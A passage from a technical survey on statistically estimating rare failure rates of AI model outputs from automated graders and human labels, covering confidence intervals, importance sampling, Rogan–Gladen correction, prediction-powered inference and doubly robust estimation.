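Frequent negative estimates are also a sign that the grader's verdicts have too much weight. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.04, the best value in this example, reduces the standard error to about 0.07 points. Only about one evaluation in twenty then gives a negative estimate, usually about 0.01 points below zero.

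### Four kinds of interval

The table shows the results of four methods applied to the 1,400 unflagged outputs. Each result is the upper end of a 95% interval for the rate of missed failures, with a 2.5% risk of error on each side. The true value is 0.10 points.

| Missed failures found | Normal | Bootstrap | Exact binomial | Betting, half stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
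| 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |

The normal interval assumes that estimates scatter symmetrically around the true rate and that the sample gives an accurate standard error. Neither assumption holds when the estimate depends on one or two failures.

The bootstrap draws 1,400 labels with replacement from the 1,400 human labels, recalculates the rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The method works with skewed results and uneven weights, but the resamples can only contain failures that people have already found. If people found none, every resample contains none, and the interval runs from zero to zero.

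An exact binomial interval extends the argument for zero failures to any count. It includes every failure rate at which a count as extreme as the observed one would not be too unlikely. Shen and colleagues use exact intervals, among other kinds, for a grader's error rates within each group of outputs. To get an interval for the whole pool, the developer calculates one for each group, multiplies its endpoints by the group's share of the pool, and adds the results. With two groups, each needs a 97.5% interval to guarantee 95% for the total. In the case with no missed failures, the total interval runs from 0.78% to 1.33%, compared with 0.80% to 1.01% for the normal interval. Intervals combined this way are often wider than necessary, because the two groups' estimates rarely err in the same direction at once.

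The exact method requires every output in a group to have the same chance of selection, since otherwise the number of failures doesn't follow a binomial distribution. It also requires the developer to fix the number of labels in advance. A developer who instead kept labeling until the normal interval was narrow enough could stop after the first few harmless outputs, when the estimated standard error is still zero.

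### Intervals that stay valid at every look

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each label, that all contain the true rate together with 95% probability. The developer can look after every label and stop at any time. Many such sequences rest on imaginary bets against each possible rate m:

1. Start with evidence of 1 against m.
2. Before each label H, choose a stake λ using only earlier labels.
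3. After seeing H, multiply the evidence by 1 + λ(H − m).
4. Reject m if the evidence ever reaches 20.

If m is the true rate, each factor averages 1, so the evidence doesn't tend to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most one in twenty. The interval is the set of rates the developer hasn't rejected.

The choice of stake matters a lot when failures are rare. The largest stake allowed when testing whether the true rate is below m is λ = −1/(1 − m). Each harmless output then multiplies the evidence by 1/(1 − m), and 1,400 of them reject every rate above 0.214%, which is exactly the earlier bound. But a single failure would permanently reduce the evidence to zero. With half that stake, a failure only halves the evidence, but the bound after 1,400 harmless outputs doubles to 0.43%. The table uses this half stake throughout. A strategy that adjusts its stakes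 to the results can do better.

Simpler confidence sequences use Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only the range of the observations. Even for a fixed number of labels, it gives an upper bound of 3.3% on the failure rate after 1,400 harmless outputs, about fifteen times the exact bound. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes that unequal weights make this worse, because a Hoeffding interval widens in proportion to the largest possible weight. Betting intervals adapt to the observed variation.

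The bets can also use the grader's verdicts. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) builds one sequence for the average automated score and another for the average human-minus-automated difference, then adds them. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) adjusts the bets themselves using side information about the unchecked items, and proves that the intervals remain valid no matter how inaccurate that information is.

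Csillag and colleagues' method needs a minimum chance of selection. They use it to estimate how common diabetes is from survey answers, with a medical diagnosis as the costly label. The largest stakes would require diagnosing every person, so the researchers cap the stakes. If people label only 2% of outputs, the factors for a failure and a harmless output can differ by at most about 2% before the correction.

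*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines betting with adaptive selection. The method uses past labels to choose which outputs people should check, and gives every output at least a minimum chance of selection. On Chatbot Arena, it needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval ten percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. An interval that wide can show whether a chatbot wins most of its comparisons, but it is too wide to be useful for a failure rate of 1%.

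### How often intervals missed the true fraud rate

Wu and colleagues measured how badly normal intervals can fail when the model also determines which items people label. They used their card-fraud dataset, in which 0.16% of transactions are fraudulent. All the true labels were known, so they could reveal a few at a time and compare each interval with the true rate. They repeated the evaluation 1,000 times at each of ten budgets. The smallest budget was 2.5% of the transactions, or about 3,560 labels. A uniform sample of that size contains only 5.6 frauds on average.

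| Method at the 2.5% budget | Share of 95% intervals containing the true rate |
|---|---|
| Guided selection from the whole pool | 64.6% |
| Guided selection in a fixed order | 82.0% |
| Prediction-powered active testing, a related guided method | 63.4% |
| Uniform selection, with model predictions | 92.1% |
| Uniform selection, without model predictions | 92.1% |

On the other seven datasets, all the methods came close to 95%. The guided methods had some protection here because half of their selection probability was spread uniformly. The method that chose from the whole pool also used a variance formula designed to widen its intervals in small samples.

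Wu and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from 39 frauds that the initial model confidently classified as legitimate. If people label none of them, both the estimate and its standard error are too low, so the interval is too narrow and centered too low. The uniform half of the selection gives each transaction about a 1.25% chance of being labeled. If these 39 had only that chance, about 61% of evaluations would include none of them. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

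Even with an unbiased estimator, a developer can get a misleading result here, because they see only one of the 1,000 repetitions. A narrow interval is therefore weak evidence unless the developer also reports the number of failures people found and the largest weights.

### Pinterest's daily measurement

The Pinterest system that Dobi and colleagues describe has to work at low rates every day. If item j had C_j views and Y_j is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the share of views that went to violations is

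θ = Σ C_j·Y_j / Σ C_j.

Each item's sampling weight combines its views and its risk score. As the system reads the day's log, it draws a random number U between 0 and 1 for each item, calculates −log(U)/weight, and keeps the items with the smallest results. Riskier and more widely viewed items are more likely to be kept, and the system doesn't need to store the full log. To estimate the share of views that went to violating items, it divides each sampled item's views by the item's chance of selection, then divides the total for violating items by the total for all sampled items.

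In production, using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. In a simulation where 0.5% of items were violations, it narrowed the interval by about 46%. Making the sampling depend more strongly on the score eventually widened the interval. Raising the score to the fourth power increased the share of violations in the sample to 20%, but the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate. The bootstrap works better here than in the running example, since the daily samples of 10,000 to 100,000 items usually contain many more violations. Pinterest also checks which items most influence each day's estimate.

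A language model labels the sampled items from their images and text, using a prompt that policy experts have reviewed. Before Pinterest launches a metric, the model must perform well enough on a gold set of items that the experts have labelled, and the rate it measures must stay close to the rate from majority votes of three human reviewers. After launch, people check a random subsample of each day's items, and Pinterest retests the model on new gold sets to detect changes in the model, the content or the policy.

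False positives are the main danger at low rates. Suppose that 0.1% of views go to violations, and that the model catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The reported rate is

0.90 × 0.1% + 0.1% × 99.9% = 0.19%,

nearly double the true one, although the model is right about 99.9% of harmless views. More than half of what it reports as violations is harmless. If it caught every violation, the reported rate would be 0.20%, so better sensitivity can't solve the problem. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to reduce false positives, while keeping sensitivity above a minimum.

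Even so, Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate, because Dobi and colleagues want to keep the main metric simple. Pinterest monitors the error rates separately and applies a correction, the Rogan–Gladen formula, only when they become large. The rule of thumb is to correct when the false positive rate is at least a tenth of the reported rate. In the example it is more than half the reported rate, so the correction would apply. Pinterest also corrects when the bias is close to the smallest change that the metric is meant to detect. Dobi and colleagues point out that the correction also adds noise, because measuring a very small false positive rate takes many human labels on harmless items.

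This policy suits a metric that mainly tracks change, since a stable error doesn't reverse the direction of a trend. It is less suitable for a published level, which could be about 10% too high before a correction was due under the rule of thumb. People can also avoid some of the noise by checking 400 random items flagged by the model, which is enough to measure the share of false flags to within about five percentage points. Violations that the model missed are harder to measure, for the same reason as in the running example.

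False positives tend to push a low rate upwards, so Pinterest is suspicious of sudden rises. It relabels the items and sends the most influential violations to experts. A team that corrected only rises would lower its published rates on average, so it should examine sudden falls just as carefully.

### Sampling harmful replies more often

A developer who has access to a model's weights can also generate outputs in which failures are more common. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful reply to one particular prompt. They use importance sampling:

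1. Alter the model's internal activations so that it refuses less often. This gives an unsafe version of the model.
2. Draw k replies from the unsafe version.
3. Give each reply x the weight w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), where P and Q are the probabilities that the original and unsafe versions produce it.
4. Average w·G over the k replies, where G is the grader's verdict.

The average weighted grade over the unsafe version's replies is Σ Q(x)·[P(x)/Q(x)]·G(x) = Σ P(x)·G(x), which is the share of the original model's replies that the grader would flag. Q must be above zero wherever P is, just as every selection probability must be above zero in the randomised correction. Angell and colleagues keep Q above zero there by mixing in the original model, or by switching to it partway through the reply.

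On benchmarks of misuse and misalignment, their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies. The ordinary estimates used for comparison were noisy. For example, ten harmful replies in 10,000 give an estimate of 0.1%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%.

The method makes harmful replies easier to find but does not correct the grader's mistakes, so its estimate is unbiased for the grader-reported rate p, not for θ. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the grader can err, and even a low error rate matters when failures are rare. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once, and gave at least one to 74.0% of them when it answered each 10,000 times. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000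 would produce at least one flag for 63% of the requests even if every reply were harmless.

The weights also make false flags harder to notice. Suppose that 0.01% of the original model's replies to a prompt are harmful, that half of the unsafe version's are, and that weights are roughly equal within each group. A harmful reply then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and a harmless one has a weight of about 2. In a sample of 500 replies from the unsafe version, the 250 harmful ones contribute 0.01% to the estimate, which is the correct rate. One false flag on a harmless reply adds 2/500, or 0.4%, forty times the true rate.

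If the grader catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 0.02% of harmless ones, the estimate averages 0.029%. But about 95% of samples contain no false flag and give roughly 0.009%, while the rest give about 0.41% or more. Most repetitions would give nearly the same estimate, and the developer would see no sign of the false positives that triple the average.

Human labels can correct this as before. If people check each reply with probability π, the value

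w·[G + (H − G)·ξ/π]

averages the true harmful rate. A disagreement now counts in proportion to its weight, so the square-root rule becomes π proportional to w·√u, where u is the probability that a human disagrees with the grader. If the grader is equally likely to be wrong about both kinds of reply, a harmless one in this example should have 10,000 times the chance of review of a harmful one. Reviewing mainly the harmful replies that the unsafe version produces in large numbers would waste most of the labels.

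The correction can also fail in practice if the unsafe version rarely produces the failures that the grader overlooks. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the definition of failure widens after sampling. A small model wrote stories and a classifier scored their toxicity. With the original threshold, their version of Angell and colleagues' method had an error of 3.2%. When they lowered the threshold and reused the samples, the estimate was 58.1% too low, because samples chosen to suit the original threshold contained too few of the stories that now counted as failures. The same problem could arise if humans define failure more broadly than the grader does.

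Their alternative draws every word from the original model. It pauses partway through the replies, copies the more promising beginnings, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights to compensate. With the lowered threshold, its errors were between 1.2% and 14.1%, depending on how it grouped the beginnings. The estimate is provably unbiased however the beginnings are grouped, but the grouping greatly affects its accuracy in practice. On another story prompt, random grouping gave an estimate of exactly zero in about 91% of runs.

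Both methods estimate the rate for one prompt at a time, and similar prompts can have very different rates. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the harmful requests without trying to defeat the safeguards. Rewording one request to the model Phi-4 raised the estimated probability of a harmful reply from five in a trillion to 0.15%. To get a failure rate for real traffic, the developer still has to average the estimates over a random sample of real prompts.

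## Methods that model the grader's error rates

The randomised correction works even if nobody knows how often the grader misses failures or flags harmless outputs. Its main rival estimates exactly those two rates. A developer who knows the sensitivity r and the false positive rate f can solve the bias formula, p = rθ + f(1 − θ), for the failure rate:

θ = (p − f)/(r − f).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model graders. After people label a calibration sample, the developer measures r on the outputs they labeled as failures and f on the rest, then runs the grader on a large pool of outputs to get p. In the running example, correcting the cheap grader's result gives (2.88% − 2%)/(0.90 − 0.02) = 1%, which is the true rate.

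### The noise in r and f

The developer has only estimates of r and f. If the calibration sample contains m₁ failures and m₀ harmless outputs, the variance is approximately

Var(θ̂) = [ p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ²·r(1 − r)/m₁ ] / (r − f)².

With 2,000 random labels, m₁ is about 20 and m₀ about 1,980. The error in f then contributes 0.35 percentage points, the error in r 0.08 and the error in p 0.06. Together they give a standard error of 0.37 points, compared with 0.32 for the plain correction, 0.22 for human labels alone and 0.19 for the correction with the best weight.

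Almost all the noise comes from f because 99% of the outputs are harmless. Overestimating f by one percentage point lowers the estimated failure rate by about 1.1 points, while overestimating r by the same amount lowers it by about 0.01. A calibration set with equal numbers of failures and harmless outputs therefore raises the standard error to 0.50 points, because it leaves only 1,000 labels for estimating f.

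The estimate is also only approximately unbiased, because the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages. With 2,000 labels, this bias is negligible, at about 0.005 points. With 200 labels, about 13% of random samples contain no failure, and the developer can't estimate r from those samples.

A weak grader magnifies errors, because the formula divides every error by r − f. In the replies that Wan and colleagues labelled, r − f was 0.92 for Llama Guard 3 but only 0.23 for OpenAI Moderation, which multiplies errors by 4.4. For a grader that flags outputs at random, r equals f and the formula divides by zero. The formula is equally unhelpful when the grader flags nothing, because p is then 0 and the estimate is zero or negative, however many failures the grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on AI agents that handle customer transactions, reports such a batch.

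Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which the method beats human labels alone, assuming an unlimited pool of graded outputs. To meet it, a grader that is equally accurate on failures and non-failures must be right at least 85% of the time, even when the failure rate is 50%, the most favourable case. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

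Sometimes the developer only needs to know whether the failure rate is below some limit α. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the limit instead of the estimate, comparing the grader-reported rate with f + (r − f)·α. For the cheap grader, a limit of 1.5% becomes 3.32%. The test still has to allow for errors in the estimates of r and f.

### Maximum likelihood recovers the lost information

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the plain correction has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the grader is perfect. The proof applies to any grader that does better than chance, provided the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same population.

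Rogan–Gladen does worse because it uses the human labels only to measure the grader's error rates, not to estimate the failure rate directly. In the earlier example, the 2,000 labelled outputs happened to include 24 failures and 70 flags, 22 of them correct. The estimates of r and f are 22/24 and 48/1,976, and the formula gives a failure rate of 0.51%, although 1.2% of the labelled outputs were failures.

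Maximum likelihood keeps the same model but uses all the data. Each labelled output falls into one of four groups:

- caught failures, with probability θr
- missed failures, with probability θ(1 − r)
- false flags, with probability (1 − θ)f
- harmless outputs that the grader passes, with probability (1 − θ)(1 − f)

The grader flags each unlabelled output with probability p. The method picks the values of θ, r and f that make all the observed counts most probable. For 0/1 verdicts, this gives the post-stratified estimate, which was 1.01% for this sample.

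Chen and colleagues show that, for 0/1 labels and large samples, maximum likelihood and the "efficient" estimator from statistical theory have the same variance as PPI with the best weight. Modelling r and f therefore doesn't improve precision in this setting. It also adds no assumption, because three numbers are enough to describe any relationship between two 0/1 verdicts.

The difference is large in practice. Chen and colleagues estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models on Chatbot Arena, using 41 to 49 human labels per pair. The graders were weak, with r − f between 0.14 and 0.46. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the 90% intervals from the three efficient methods were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, while those from plain PPI were 35 to 44 points wide. Rogan–Gladen's were 76 to 96 points wide, which makes them almost useless for estimating a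 rate that must lie between 0% and 100%.

### Reusing the error rates on a new model

Rogan–Gladen's one real advantage is that r and f are properties of the grader, so a developer might measure them once and apply them to every later model without buying new labels.

Suppose a new model fails 5% of the time and the automated grader's error rates stay the same. The grader then flags 0.90 × 5% + 0.02 × 95% = 6.4% of the new model's outputs. The table shows the developer's estimates of the new model's failure rate when reusing labels from the old model, which failed 1% of the time.

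| What the developer reuses | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| r and f (Rogan–Gladen) | (6.4% − 2%)/0.88 | 5.0% |
| The old bias (plain PPI) | 6.4% − 1.88% | 4.5% |
| The old failure rate and best weight (tuned PPI) | 1% + 0.31 × (6.4% − 2.88%) | 2.1% |

The method that is most precise with fresh labels performs worst with old ones, because its weight reflects the share of the grader's flags that are real failures. That share was 31% for the old model and is 70% for the new one.

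Lee and colleagues argue against PPI for cases where the share of failures differs between the calibration set and the tested model's outputs, but the grader's error rates on each kind of output stay the same. Rogan–Gladen remains valid in these cases and PPI does not. In a simulation, they fixed the tested model's accuracy at 50% and varied accuracy in the calibration set from 25% to 75%, and only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which favours a method based on continuous scores, acknowledges the same advantage for Rogan–Gladen when the evaluator can't control where the calibration labels come from. The argument doesn't apply when people label a random sample of the new model's own outputs, because the labelled outputs then come from the same distribution as the rest.

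James Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that PPI is unbiased under reuse only if its weight is 1/(r − f), which is 1.14 for the cheap grader. With that weight, the PPI formula reduces exactly to Rogan–Gladen, so it is just as sensitive to a small r − f.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to estimate how often pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. It took the classifier's error rates from a calibration set built around AI reviews and applied them to pairs of human reviews too, although the set contained no such pairs. The paper calls this "a plausible but untested assumption".

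### When the error rates change

Suppose the new model fails 1% of the time, like the old one, but writes more about sensitive topics, which raises f from 0.02 to 0.03. The grader flags 0.90 × 1% + 0.03 × 99% = 3.87% of its outputs. Using the old error rates, the developer reports a failure rate of (3.87% − 2%)/0.88 = 2.1%, more than double the true rate. The developer can't detect this error from the grader's scores alone, because a real rise in failures would look the same.

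Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the general result. If the true rates on the new model are r′ and f′, the large-sample bias is

[ θ(r′ − r) + (1 − θ)(f′ − f) ] / (r − f).

When failures are rare, a change in f shifts the estimate far more than an equal change in sensitivity. Sensitivity would have to fall by half, from 0.90 to 0.45, to lower the estimate from 1% to 0.49%.

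Changes of this size do occur. The counts from Wan and colleagues can be used to test reuse, with Llama-2 as the old model and Llama-3 as the new one. People judged 5.0% of Llama-3's replies harmful.

| Grader | Uncorrected rate for Llama-3 | Corrected with Llama-2's error rates |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 7.7% | 18.5% |
| HarmBench classifier | 1.9% | 0.9% |

Both corrections move the estimate further from the rate based on human labels. Part of the error is due to chance, because Llama-2 gave only 22 harmful replies, but a developer who reused these rates would be exposed to the same kind of chance error.

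Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested whether error rates measured on one version of a coding agent can be reused on later versions. Three language models graded the agent's software patches for 250 tasks, and the projects' own tests determined which patches worked. Over 20 pairs of versions, estimates of the difference between old and new based on the graders' raw verdicts were off by 3.8 percentage points. Correcting with the old version's error rates raised the error to 19.5 points. Some of the increase would occur even with constant error rates, because the correction also amplifies the noise in r and f. But the error rates did change, with graders accepting a larger share of failed patches from more capable agents. Eight configurations of a different agent showed the same pattern on the same tasks.

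Fiedler studied the reuse of a correction in simulations and a case study. In the simulations, two models differed in accuracy by five points, and the grader was better at judging one than the other. As this difference in the grader's performance grew, the reused correction became more biased, until it did worse than no correction.

The case study compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with an answer key. The graders saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and judged whether the reasoning led to the correct one. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate. These are the estimates of its lead with Mistral Large as grader:

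| Method | Estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned PPI, each model's own labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The reused correction ranks the wrong model as better with high confidence, and by a wider margin than the raw scores do. Only tuned PPI gets the direction of the difference right, but its interval also misses the true value.

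Fiedler recommends that evaluators report Youden's J (r − f) and the difference in J between the models (ΔJ), both with confidence intervals. In biology, J was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen, a clear warning. In mathematics, the interval for ΔJ included zero, but the reused correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points even though the models were practically tied. Fiedler therefore treats a small ΔJ as necessary but not sufficient for reusing a correction.

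ΔJ is even less reassuring when failures are rare, because it gives r and f equal weight. The rise in f from 0.02 to 0.03 changes J by only 0.01 but doubles the estimate. A developer would need well over a thousand human labels on the new model to detect such a rise, and could use those labels to estimate the model's failure rate directly.

Another response is to let the error rates depend on features of the output. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of web-browsing agents in which three graders recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest runs but only 18% to 48% among the longest. If length explains the change, a developer can measure the error rates separately for short and long runs and reuse those rates. But this needs many labels. With 48 combinations of length, task type and tool use, the average error was still 7.7 points after 4,800 calibration labels. Checking a random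 12% of the new agents' runs kept the average error at about 2 points.

### Regression models of grader error

The UK AI Security Institute's framework treats the grader's bias as something to estimate alongside the evaluation. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, fit one regression to scores from both people and automated graders. For 0/1 verdicts, a simple version is

log-odds of a "failure" verdict = β₀ + β₁·(grader) + β₂·(model) + β₃·(grader × model).

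The log-odds of a probability q is ln(q/(1 − q)), which lets the terms be added without pushing q outside the range 0 to 1. β₁ measures how much harsher or more lenient the automated grader is than people, and β₂ measures how much the models differ. β₃ measures whether the grader scores one model differently from another, for example by giving higher scores to outputs from its own model family. Further terms can cover output length, individual test questions and scores from 1 to 10.

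The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each coefficient instead of a single number. UK AISI chose this approach because evaluation data are often noisy or scarce. With several graders, the regression also pulls each grader's estimate towards the average for graders of the same type, which reduces noise when some have scored few outputs.

The framework can also show why graders disagree. In one example, agreement between people and automated graders was worse than chance, but it rose substantially once Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average harshness, so most of the disagreement was systematic. All their examples use simulated data, so they show what the method can detect but not how large these biases are in real graders.

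β₁ compares overall scores, so it can be close to zero for a poor grader whose misses and false flags cancel. It also varies with the model's failure rate, even when r and f are constant. For the cheap grader, the gap between its log-odds and the human ones is 1.08 when the model fails 1% of the time and 0.26 when it fails 5% of the time. The regression would give a non-zero β₃ for these two models, although the grader's error rates are identical on both. A non-zero β₃ is therefore a reason to check r and f on each model, but it doesn't prove that they have changed.

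### When to accept some bias

The method of Shen and colleagues uses maximum likelihood but keeps r and f within their estimated ranges, accepting some bias in exchange for less noise. In the sample with 48 false flags among 1,976 harmless outputs, the 75% range for f runs from about 2.1% to 2.9%. Ordinary maximum likelihood estimates f at 2.0%, which happens to be correct. The constraint raises the estimate to 2.1% and lowers the estimated failure rate from 1.01% to about 0.93%.

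In this sample the constraint makes the estimate less accurate, but on average it can improve accuracy by ruling out implausible values. It reportedly cuts squared error by up to 9%, or 30% when the ranges depend on the grader's confidence. Getting the same reductions from human labels alone would take about 10% and 43% more of them.

The mathematical analysis covers a simpler case, in which the developer fixes r and f at slightly wrong values. The resulting bias stays the same as people add labels, but the advantage in variance shrinks, so the biased estimate is better only below some number of labels. At a 1% failure rate, a mistake in f causes 99 times as much bias as an equal mistake in r.

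The same trade-off applies to reusing error rates from an old model. Suppose the developer measured the cheap grader's error rates with 2,000 labels on the old model and can afford only 200 on the new one. Even with the best weight, the new labels give a standard error of about 0.60 points. The reused rates give a standard error of 0.37 points, plus a bias of about 1.1 times any change in f. Reuse is more accurate if f has changed by less than about 0.4 points. If the developer can afford 2,000 new labels, their standard error falls to 0.19 points, and reuse is worse even if f hasn't changed.

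A biased estimate is therefore reasonable for a single early decision, when labels are scarce and the developer has good reason to think the bias is small, for instance after a minor update to the same model. It is a poor choice for a published confidence interval, because a bias of half a standard error lowers the coverage of a 95% interval to 92%, and one of a full standard error lowers it to 83%.

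It is also a poor choice for comparing models that the grader may treat differently, or for averaging many evaluations. Over 24 monthly evaluations with 2,000 labels each, the standard error of the average falls to 0.04 points. A constant bias of 0.1 points, too small to notice in a single month, is more than twice that standard error.

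## What the human labels must satisfy

The randomised correction is provably unbiased however accurate the grader is, provided the human labels meet three conditions. The labelled outputs must be chosen at random, with probabilities that the developer knows. They must come from the same model, prompts and period as the reported failure rate. The labels must also record the verdict that the developer wants to measure.

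### Labels that chance did not choose

A developer may already have human labels for outputs that users complained about, and may want to use them instead of paying for a random sample. Suppose users complain about 10% of failures and 0.1% of harmless outputs. In the running example, they would complain about 100 failures and 99 harmless outputs. The developer may also have labels from an old validation set, but such a set often contains too large a share of difficult cases. The table shows what happens when the developer calculates the automated grader's average error on such labels and subtracts it from the failure rate the grader reported, 2.88%.

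| Source of the labels | Average of G − H, in points | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the 100,000 outputs | +1.88 | 1.00% |
| User complaints | −4.03 | 6.91% |
| Validation set with 5% failures | +1.40 | 1.48% |
| Validation set with 50% failures | −4.00 | 6.88% |

Using the complaints moves the correction in the wrong direction, because the grader makes about five misses for every false flag among them but about twenty false flags for every miss in the full pool. Post-stratification does even worse, giving 11.9%. More complaints would narrow the interval but not correct the estimate.

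Dividing by the selection probability can't fix this, because the chance of a complaint depends on whether the output failed, and the developer doesn't know which of the other outputs failed. Some failures also have almost no chance of drawing a complaint. For example, a user who asked for help with a crime and got it has no reason to complain.

The Rogan–Gladen formula would still give 1% in this invented case, because r and f are the same among the complaints as in the full pool. With real complaints, r and f probably differ, since users notice some kinds of failure more easily than others.

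A validation set is even less reliable if the developer has also used it to tune the grader. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a grader whose prompt was tuned on 15 code directories until 80% of its verdicts exactly matched the human labels. With the same prompt, only 51.9% matched on the full set of 54 repositories.

Kim criticises the common practice of comparing a grader with experts on a convenience sample and discarding the expert ratings once agreement looks high enough. In one study Kim cites, agreement between experts and a language model varied from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of empathic communication, on a scale (kappa) where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The agreement measured on a convenience sample could fall almost anywhere in that range, depending on the cases it contained.

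### Doubly robust estimation

If the developer doesn't know the selection probabilities, they can try to estimate them. A doubly robust estimator combines two models. One predicts the failure rate m(x) of outputs with features x, such as topic, length and the grader's verdict. The other predicts the probability π(x) that people labelled such an output. With hats for the predictions, the estimate is

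θ̂ = (1/N) Σ [m̂(x) + (H − m̂(x))·ξ/π̂(x)].

This is the randomised correction with m̂ in place of the grader's verdict and an estimated probability in place of a known one. For outputs with features x, its bias is

(m̂ − m)·(1 − π/π̂).

The bias is the product of the two models' errors, so it vanishes if either model is right. Suppose 4% of the outputs on some topic are failures, but the first model predicts 2%. Suppose also that people labelled 3% of the outputs on that topic, but the second model predicts 2%. The bias is (−2) × (1 − 1.5) = +1 percentage point. If the second model had predicted 0.1%, the bias would be +58 points, because the estimate divides by a probability that is thirty times too small.

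The formula also requires that, among outputs with the same features, whether an output is selected for labeling doesn't depend on the human verdict. Selecting outputs because users complained about them breaks this condition, and no model of π(x) can fix that.

Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, tested what happens when both models are somewhat wrong. They simulated a population with a true average of 210, in which half the values were missing and the observed half averaged 200. The models used distorted versions of the variables that determined the values and which of them were missing. Both models looked trustworthy by the usual checks, and their predictions correlated at about 0.9 with those of the correct models. None of the doubly robust methods did better than filling in the missing values with the first model's predictions. Kang and Schafer conclude that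 "two wrong models are not better than one", at least in some settings.

Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues apply the idea to ratings of AI outputs in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025; ICLR 2026). They consider three problems together: the rated conversations differ from those of interest, the raters differ from the people whose opinion matters, and some raters drop out. A language model rates each output while playing a person of a given age, gender or background, and these "persona" ratings help predict the human ones. A second model learns the weights. The better version of this second model learns each weight directly rather than as a ratio of two estimates, which avoids some extreme weights.

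The researchers tested the method on fully synthetic data and on two sets of real conversations. In PRISM, GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings of helpfulness from 1 to 100. In DICES, people had rated 300 conversations for harm from 1 to 4. They varied the mismatch between samples, the dropout and the quality of the persona ratings, and ran 40 trials per setting. The table gives averages over these conditions.

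| Method | Coverage of 95% intervals, synthetic | Coverage, PRISM | Coverage, DICES | Average error, DICES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the available human ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0.10 |
| PPI++ | 3% | 0% | 1% | 0.06 |
| Recalibrated PPI | 56% | 66% | 40% | 0.04 |
| Doubly robust, two separate weight models | 85% | 82% | 32% | 0.05 |
| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 100% | 93% | 86% | 0.02 |

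PPI++ performs badly because it assumes that the labelled outputs represent the rest. The best method does much better, but its intervals still miss the true value too often on the data with real human ratings. The test also favoured this method because the mismatch and dropout were simulated from features it could use. In most conditions, the persona ratings were also human ratings with added error. Real models' ratings correlated less with the human ratings (0.23 for GPT-4o Mini and 0.43 for GPT-5) but still improved the estimates.

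Dropout can also bias a random sample. Guerdan and colleagues note that the original DICES study excluded 19 of its 123 raters for failing attention checks, and that 104 of PRISM's 1,500 participants gave no ratings after an initial survey. If reviewers in the running example skip 30% of the real failures because they find them distressing, and the developer ignores the missing labels, the stratified estimate averages 0.77% instead of 1%. Replacing skipped outputs with new random ones wouldn't help, since reviewers would skip those selectively too. The developer should send each skipped output to another reviewer until it has a label.

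Doubly robust estimation is therefore a way to use existing labels whose selection probabilities are unknown. For new labels, selecting items at random with a known probability is easier and safer than modelling an unknown one.

### Drift between the labels and the reported rate

Even a random sample of labels goes out of date when users bring new topics, the developer changes the system prompt, or the grader's provider updates its model. When the cheap grader's false positive rate rose from 0.02 to 0.03 in the earlier example, the reported failure rate rose to 3.87%, although the true rate was still 1%. If the developer pools equal numbers of labels from before and after the change, the interval is narrower than with the new labels alone, but the estimate is worse. The correction subtracts 2.37 points, halfway between the old bias and the new one, which gives a failure rate of 1.5% instead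 of 1%.

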